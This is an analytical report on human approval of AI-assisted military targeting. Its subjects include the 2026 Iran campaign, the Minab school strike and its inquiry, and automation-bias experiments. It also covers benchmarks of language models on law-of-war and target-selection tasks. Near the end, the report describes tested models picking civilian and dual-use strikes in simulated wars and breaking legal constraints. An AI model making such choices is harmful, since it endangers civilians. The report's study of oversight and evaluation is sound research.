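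Cukor's percentages are surely rough. The official may also have meant that the two gains add up to a factor of fifteen, which would leave more than six hours. But readers can still use the arithmetic to judge such claims. Software can save a great deal of time without reducing human analysis, as long as it saves no more time than people used to spend collecting data.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's role is well established in general terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The reports on Claude are based largely on the Washington Post's reporting. For example, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude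 central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) repeats the Post's statement that the military used its most advanced AI yet to strike those 1,000 targets. Many other articles also repeat the Post's account, so their number is not evidence of independent confirmation.

Staff had prepared many of the targets long before the attack. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Defense One describes a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. *Old intelligence and AI?*, a report from the Independent carried by Newswav, adds that staff put hundreds of new locations on potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. None of these accounts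 gives a total or says how many of the first thousand targets were new.

The pace of the campaign offers some indirect evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports nearly 2,000 targets after 100 hours, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports 13,000 by 6 April.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
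|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Next 76 hours | Nearly 1,000 more | About 300 |
| From then until 6 April | About 11,000 more | About 330 |

The averages are approximate, and the Examiner's number refers to warplanes, so it may leave out missiles fired from ships. Even so, the first day was about three times as intense as the days that followed. An attacker that chooses when to start a war can spend weeks preparing for the first day and moving aircraft and missiles into position. The thousand targets are therefore poor evidence of how many targets AI can find in a day, or of how long people spent on each one.

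The later strikes would be more informative, because at over 300 a day for five weeks, staff presumably had to find new targets or recheck old ones while the fighting went on. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, which would matter more as the prepared ones ran out. Sources cited by Axios said that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026) reports this in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* as a sign that striking targets quickly had not won the war.

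O'Connor also quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks operators have so little time to review each file that mistakes are inevitable. He adds that because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence, one design flaw can affect many recommendations at once, whereas an analyst's bad habit affects only that analyst's files.

### The school in Minab

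At around 10:45 on the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher. According to Just Security, the weapon was a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate it.

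The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites satellite images showing that the building was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

Nearly all the explanations for the strike begin with an outdated record. The military's preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the building as part of the base. The New York Times suggested that nobody had corrected the record partly because the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. A database this large will always contain some old entries, so the harder question is why no later check caught this one.

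Two reports describe warnings that had no effect. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's account, from three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder summarizes it, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because the systems were not connected.

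Both accounts could be true, but they describe different failures. A reviewer who dismisses an alert has made a decision, possibly a reckless one, while a reviewer who never receives the note may approve the file even after checking it carefully. Requiring more time for each approval might have helped in the first case but would have done little in the second.

Over-reliance on AI is the third explanation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's findings from interviews with people involved in the internal review. Military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours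 to minutes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and satellite images.

Albergotti had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who built the target list, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made their mistake. Even an internet search might have found the school. Reviewers normally check each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can have image-analysis software compare new satellite pictures with old ones. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab, and reviewers working from the old record would have had little reason to request it.

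Bloomberg's account is stronger than Albergotti's because it came later and drew on people who took part in the review. It weakens the claim that AI had no role but does not contradict the rest of the earlier account. People made the original error, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. Both happened years before Claude reached classified networks, so such mistakes do not require a language model.

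It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff with a paper list would have had the same wrong label, but they would have worked more slowly, which might have given someone time to notice. By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg reports that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site. Defense One concludes that the pace of targeting had overwhelmed the ability to verify targets. That may be right, and CNN's report of "expediency" supports it, but a lack of staff could equally explain a missed check.

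Claude's part in this strike is unknown. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the functions of Maven that Claude powers. The case is therefore evidence about how people handle recommendations from targeting software, but not yet about the reliability of language models.

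It is still useful for judging the CCW text. Staff had a specific building on their list, someone approved it, and a missile flew to the coordinates, so the strike probably falls outside paragraph 25, no matter how brief the approval was.

The strike also suggests that lack of time is only one reason an approval can be nominal. If the reviewer's screen and the software's recommendation draw on the same record, extra time won't help the reviewer find an error in that record. The reviewer will almost never catch such an error without checking something the software did not use, such as a recent photograph or the school's website.

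### What Palantir and Anthropic said

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. That may be correct in a narrow sense. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and a program that turns a wrong label into a recommendation has not malfunctioned. But designers could have made the software withhold recommendations based on old records until someone checked them. If CNN's sources are right that alerts existed and staff could proceed regardless, the design of those alerts deserves as much attention as the accuracy of the code. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, so they do not get them.

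Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the strike in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. The Next Web quotes him as calling it "a really terrible thing to happen" and saying that Anthropic does not know exactly how the military used its models. He also said that the use had not violated the company's policies, because they require that "a human makes the final decision" and the military had apparently followed that requirement.

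The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile. They are compatible if Amodei was relying on the Pentagon's general policy, which Defense One describes as requiring humans to select all targets. In that case, though, Amodei was using the policy to infer what had happened in Minab. The principle is also easy to satisfy, since even a nominal approval counts as a final decision.

David Petraeus, a retired general, made the same assumption about the approval in October, when he said that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. Bloomberg's reporting does not contradict it, since Bloomberg did not find that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

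Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, is more worried about the quality of the approval. At a Stanford workshop in June, he warned that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgement. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he said.

### The Pentagon inquiry

A preliminary assessment found within two weeks that the United States was at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. An official told NPR that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued.

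An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published the AP's reconstruction in July, when more than 120 days had passed without a final account. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress called on 13 July for the findings to be published. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion article from the same month, stated that the investigation was finished and that Congress had not seen the results.

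On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Newspaper reports of what Pentagon investigators "found" about Minab therefore rely on people who described the findings, and outsiders can't check whether those people described all of them.

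### Facts that would show whether the approvals were nominal

The Pentagon probably already has the records it would need to determine whether the approval in Minab was nominal and, to some extent, whether other approvals in the campaign were.

| Missing fact | What it would show | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Which images and documents the approving staff opened, and when | Whether anyone looked beyond the record that Maven used | The usual practice of a review 24 to 48 hours before a strike |
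| Whether an alert about old intelligence reached them | Whether they dismissed a warning or never saw one | CNN's and the Los Angeles Times's differing accounts |
| How many of Maven's proposals staff rejected, and why | Whether reviewers separated good targets from bad ones | No figures |
| How many first-day targets people had fully checked before the war | How much depended on the last approval | A list built over decades, with hundreds of late additions |
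| What staff asked Claude about the site, and what it answered | Whether a language model repeated or hid the error | Anthropic says it does not know how the military used its models |

The first two facts would almost settle whether the approval at Minab was a real check. It was a real check that failed if, according to the logs, an officer opened a recent satellite image and misread it. If nobody opened anything except Maven's entry, the approval was nominal, regardless of the officer's rank or the time spent.

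A single strike would not settle the question for the other 13,000 targets. The most useful record for those would be the rejections and the reasons for them. A count alone could mislead, since staff may turn down targets because aircraft are busy or the weather is bad. Investigators would also need to examine a sample of approved targets after the strikes to find the errors that reviewers missed. Lewis considers this a greater risk than whether a person or a machine decides. If nobody assesses the results of operations that use AI, the military cannot tell whether its tools are making mistakes more or less common.

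## Experiments and accident inquiries on people who approve machine recommendations

Without the Pentagon's records, the best evidence on how often reviewers reject wrong targets comes from experiments in which researchers mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones people reject. Most of these experiments tested students, online volunteers or medical staff, so the results need some adjustment before anyone applies them to targeting officers. Inquiries into three cases in which air-defence crews mistakenly fired on aircraft help with that adjustment, because the crews were trained and the aircraft were real.

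### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An officer makes this error by approving a vehicle workshop as a missile-repair site when the drone footage shows only buses. An omission error is failing to notice something, such as a school next door, because the machine did not flag it.

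In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had eighty students each complete eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when an event occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

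Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with only 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They therefore caught about 35 percent of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 percent when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). Reminding reviewers that software makes mistakes may do little if they already believe it.

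The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. An armed force that adopted a tool like this could make fewer mistakes in total but start making a kind that its staff had hardly made before. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the new mistakes do, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

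### Tasks modelled on targeting

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied a decision that the US Navy expected operators of a new Tomahawk cruise missile to face. Operators can redirect the missile in flight, so when a new target appears they must choose which missile to divert, weighing fuel, warheads and the targets they would give up. Sixty-four engineering students made this choice from a printed table after about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz. Each student chose once with only the table and once with added symbols that ranked three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

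The ranking made students considerably faster but not significantly more accurate overall. It accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in decision time not due to other factors in the design (a partial eta squared of 0.374). Students who received a wrong ranking gave more wrong answers than those who received a correct one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.4 percent of the time. They decided just as quickly when the ranking was wrong, which suggests that many did not notice the conflict with their briefing.

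Cummings and Guerlain responded by redesigning the next prototype so that software would still work out which missiles could reach the new target in time, but would not rank them. A language model designed the same way would list candidate buildings with their sources without recommending one. In both cases, software would still narrow the options.

The same paper uses a ten-level scale of automation that closely matches the set-ups considered earlier. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. An experiment at MIT tested a veto arrangement with operators who each managed four simulated drones. Operators under this arrangement performed best on several measures but also showed signs of automation bias.

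Researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Penn State tested how far people would follow worthless advice from a robot. Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 650 milliseconds, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants were reminded in the instructions that mistakes could kill children.

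When the robot disagreed with their choice of "civilian" or "enemy", 135 laboratory participants reversed it 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. The 423 online participants reversed theirs 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Making the robot more talkative and humanlike increased reversals by only three or four percentage points. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the thought of killing had some effect.

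These alarming figures partly reflect how the researchers set up the task. Participants were unsure of their memory, got no feedback on earlier answers, and could not discover that the robot was guessing, so deferring to a second opinion was fairly sensible. Targeting staff can be in a similar position, since they may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether an earlier strike hit the right people.

A larger experiment used advice that was sometimes useful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) builds on a task that Horowitz and Kahn gave in 2022 to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, correct or incorrect at random, that the researchers attributed to either an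 algorithm or a human analyst.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. That is plausible, but changing an answer is an error only when the advice is wrong, so a low rate could come from good judgement or from stubbornness.

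### Reasons written by a language model

Unlike a ranking symbol, a language model's recommendation can come with a paragraph of reasons. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such reasons help people find errors. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but probably could not solve problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers.

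| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Reasons for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Reasons for and against it | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| The model's full working | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary of the working | 49.0% | 34.0% |

One-sided reasons made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only reasons for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. People who saw the full working were right overall as often as those who saw reasons for and against (60.4 percent), because they accepted more correct answers. But people who saw reasons for and against were best at rejecting wrong answers, which matters most in targeting.

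Even that advantage is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 7-point difference between two-sided reasons and no reasons therefore has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support. Its participants also judged a language model's answers, and those who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. However, this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the effect the researchers had predicted was not significant.

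All five groups were poor at separating wrong recommendations from right ones. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, reviewers with these rejection rates would reduce the error rate among approved recommendations from 10 percent to between 7 and 9 percent. By design, the participants could not check the answers, so they are a fair model of an officer who reads only the software's paragraph but not of an analyst who has the original footage. They also saw far more wrong answers than a working system should produce.

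Medical studies suggest why access to the evidence matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice helped greatly and wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help. So a paragraph about the workshop should at least make it easy to open the footage it cites, because a well-written paragraph without that link could make review worse.

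### Time pressure, training and accountability

Time pressure has had smaller effects in experiments than the debate about rushed approvals might suggest. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, missile-strike planners used the software significantly more often when they had less time, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and more obscured aircraft, so time pressure may not have caused any of the increase.

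These results come from tasks that people could complete within the time limit. Reviewers who have too little time can't do the check, whatever their attitude to the machine. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each person, which isn't enough to watch five minutes of drone footage.

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same flight task. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

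| Remedy | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Unannounced events missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (told they could check) | 3.84 | No effect from any remedy: 1.85 of six on average |
| Told that they must check | 3.31, not a significant improvement | |
| Taught about both errors | 2.59 | |
| "Verify" beside each instruction | No significant effect | |
| A second person | No significant effect | |

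A short briefing about the errors raised the share of wrong instructions people caught from about 36 to 57 percent. It did not reduce omissions, where people miss events the machine hasn't announced. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while they can notice an unannounced event only if they are already looking.

The second person's failure matters for armed forces because they often require several signatures. On average, participants followed 54 percent of the wrong instructions. If two people's mistakes were independent, both would follow the same wrong instruction only about 29 percent of the time. But the partners watched the same screen and aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Two officers who read the same model's summary in a busy targeting cell are in much the same position.

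Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this correlation is weak evidence that a commander could produce the feeling. The study still weakens the argument that a human signature improves review merely because it makes a named officer responsible.

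Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An officer who never opened a satellite image could likewise tell investigators, in good faith, that one had confirmed the target. Investigators therefore have good reason to prefer software logs to recollections.

### From students and volunteers to officers

Trained officers would probably do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks that resembled their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

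Kahn and colleagues provide the most direct military comparison. In 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers roughly half as often. They did so 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing tests. The description made almost no difference to the public.

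Kahn and colleagues regard this as better calibrated trust and suggest that military education may be responsible. The cadets' greater skill at the task is at least as likely to explain part of the difference. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, about the rate of a coin toss. People who can already do a task have less reason to change their answers. The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was correct, so trusting a well-tested adviser had no particular value in this experiment, although it is a sound habit.

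*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82 to 46 percent. The radiologists were doing a familiar task with the evidence in front of them, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

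Experiments also need many wrong recommendations to produce usable statistics, so participants in some of them see the machine fail far more often than an officer would. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row may therefore be less likely to notice the next mistake than a student who has just seen four mistakes in eight recommendations.

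The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It is therefore unwise to assume that people in a targeting cell would catch errors at the rate found in any particular study. It is reasonable to expect officers to catch more errors than online volunteers when they know the area and can see independent evidence. There is much less reason to expect this when they have only the software's summary, because they then have little to apply their training to.

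### Distrust and the USS *Vincennes*

People can also rely too little on a machine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently did not adopt some of its better answers.

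The harm from distrusting a machine's targeting advice depends on what it recommends. An officer who rejects a correct target loses a military opportunity, but rejecting a correct warning that a building is a school may kill the children inside.

The usual military example is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

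The Navy's inquiry recovered the data from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending and picking up speed. The inquiry concluded that they were under stress and expecting an attack, and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

Aegis recorded and displayed the readings, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew misread correct data. Kahn and colleagues describe the incident as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, and they cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of automated advice. That overstates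 what Aegis did, since it made no recommendation for the crew to distrust.

Training officers to trust software more would not have helped much on the *Vincennes*, but a display that plainly showed the aircraft gaining height might have. A language model could in principle write "climbing since take-off" at the top of the screen, but it could also wrongly write "descending" just as fluently.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

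On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq War, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. The crew's training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

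The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Waiting could have saved the aircraft even if nobody had scrutinized the classification further. But if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, it might have hit the battery in that time, and the crew believed they were defending themselves. Staff who plan an attack on a workshop can usually wait without that kind of risk.

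A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had designed it for, but in Iraq, Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once. A low error rate can still make a large share of alarms false if real targets are even rarer than errors.

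*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case of bias arising from organizational policies and procedures. The inquiries fit that description fairly well. The Patriot crews behaved much as they had been trained to, so individual inattention explains only a small part of the shootings.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied several shootdowns, including those by Patriot systems and the USS *Vincennes*. They conclude that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system makes targeting decisions and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can scrutinize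 its choices. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient.

These accident cases were selected because they were failures, and air-defence systems have also tracked a great many aircraft without shooting at them, so the cases cannot provide an error rate. They do show that trained military crews make both kinds of mistake, even with lives at stake and a person formally in charge. One crew believed a wrong classification, and another misread correct data.

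### Tempo, staffing and catch rate

The following calculations are illustrations, not estimates for any real operation. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as American forces struck on the first day of the war on Iran. A single reviewer who never rested would have 86.4 seconds for each target.

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 10,000 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the force would need seven reviewers on duty at all times, or 21 people in eight-hour shifts. Those seven would be busy more than 99 percent of the time, and any burst of proposals would create a queue that took days to clear. Having ten on duty at a time would be more realistic.

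Neither number is large for a force that can attack 1,000 targets in a day. Good reviewers may be scarce, since they need security clearance, knowledge of the area and skill with images. But the software does not require reviews as short as 86 seconds, so a commander who allows only that long per target at this tempo is mostly making a staffing choice.

The number of wrong approvals follows from a different calculation. With N proposals, an error rate e and a catch rate c, reviewers approve

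N × e × (1 − c)

wrong targets. For 1,000 proposals of which 10 percent are wrong, that is 80 wrong approvals at a catch rate of 0.2, and 10 at a catch rate of 0.9.

| Situation | Proposals | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review | 1,000 | 10% | 0.2 | 80 |
| Strong review | 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| Weak review at twice the tempo | 2,000 | 10% | 0.2 | 160 |
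| Weak review of a more accurate model | 1,000 | 5% | 0.2 | 40 |
| Two weak reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 1,000 | 10% | 0.36 | 64 |
| Two weak reviewers who make the same mistakes | 1,000 | 10% | 0.2 | 80 |

The formula doesn't include the number of reviewers or the time they spend, which matter only if they change the catch rate. Ten minutes with the original footage could raise it a great deal, but the same time spent on the model's own summary might not raise it at all.

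Tempo, staffing and catch rate therefore need to be considered separately. With enough people, a force can keep a high tempo and still give each target ten minutes. Those people may still catch few errors if they have no independent information to check the recommendations against. At a constant catch rate, doubling the tempo doubles the number of wrong approvals, even if the force doubles its staff to keep the time per target the same.

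Better training would help moderately. If officers caught errors at the same rates as Skitka's students, about 64 wrong approvals would remain in the first example after the ordinary briefing, and about 43 after the briefing on automation bias. That is a large improvement, but most commanders would still find 43 wrong approvals hard to justify.

Improving the model does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong approvals. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors, which leaves 20 wrong approvals in every 1,000 proposals. An update then halves the error rate to 5 percent, but the reviewers relax because they see fewer mistakes, and they catch only half of them, which leaves 25 wrong approvals. A force that tested only the model would record the lower error rate but not the increase in wrong approvals.

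## Tests of language models on military and targeting tasks

The number of wrong approvals also depends on how often the model is wrong, and no public test has measured that error rate on real target files. Researchers have instead tested commercial models on historical battles, invented crises, disaster reports and everyday pictures. Each of these tasks resembles part of an intelligence officer's work.

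### Choosing targets under the law of armed conflict

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The models must recommend a course of action in scenarios that contain legal difficulties, such as human shields or a military objective beside a protected building. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal tests in which the recommendation stayed within the law.

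| Model | Compliance | Refused to answer | Legal constraints recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (runs on a laptop) | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent. Li and colleagues think most violations happen because models fail to identify the rules that apply, since the models that identified more constraints also complied more often. That is plausible, but stronger models do better at nearly everything, so a correlation across nine models is weak evidence of the cause. The grading is also somewhat suspect because the three judges, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, were also being tested. Claude and GPT took the top two places, and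 DeepSeek led the open-source group.

Small models did far worse, and compressing them made the results worse still. Storing the Llama model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent. An army might compress a model this way to run it in a vehicle without a data link.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested target choice more directly. In each simulation, six invented countries fought an air war over 14 turns, with one model playing all six. Every turn, each country picked three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military, dual-use and purely civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model.

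| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The first column looks worse than the second. Each simulation involves 252 choices, because six countries take three actions per turn for 14 turns, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target about 1.4 percent of the time. The trend within each simulation is more worrying. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

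The menu labeled its targets with entries such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so a model that picked one had not mistaken it for something else. In real targeting, the more likely error is to describe a school as a barracks, and this design cannot detect that. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is even further from testing for this error, because it consists of questions about the American law-of-war manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. A model could answer all of them correctly and still not notice that a building is a clinic.

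### Simulated crises

The largest recent tests concern nuclear weapons. They measure how stable a model's advice is but give no error rate for target files. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. Varying the country being advised and the framing produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options reshuffled, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

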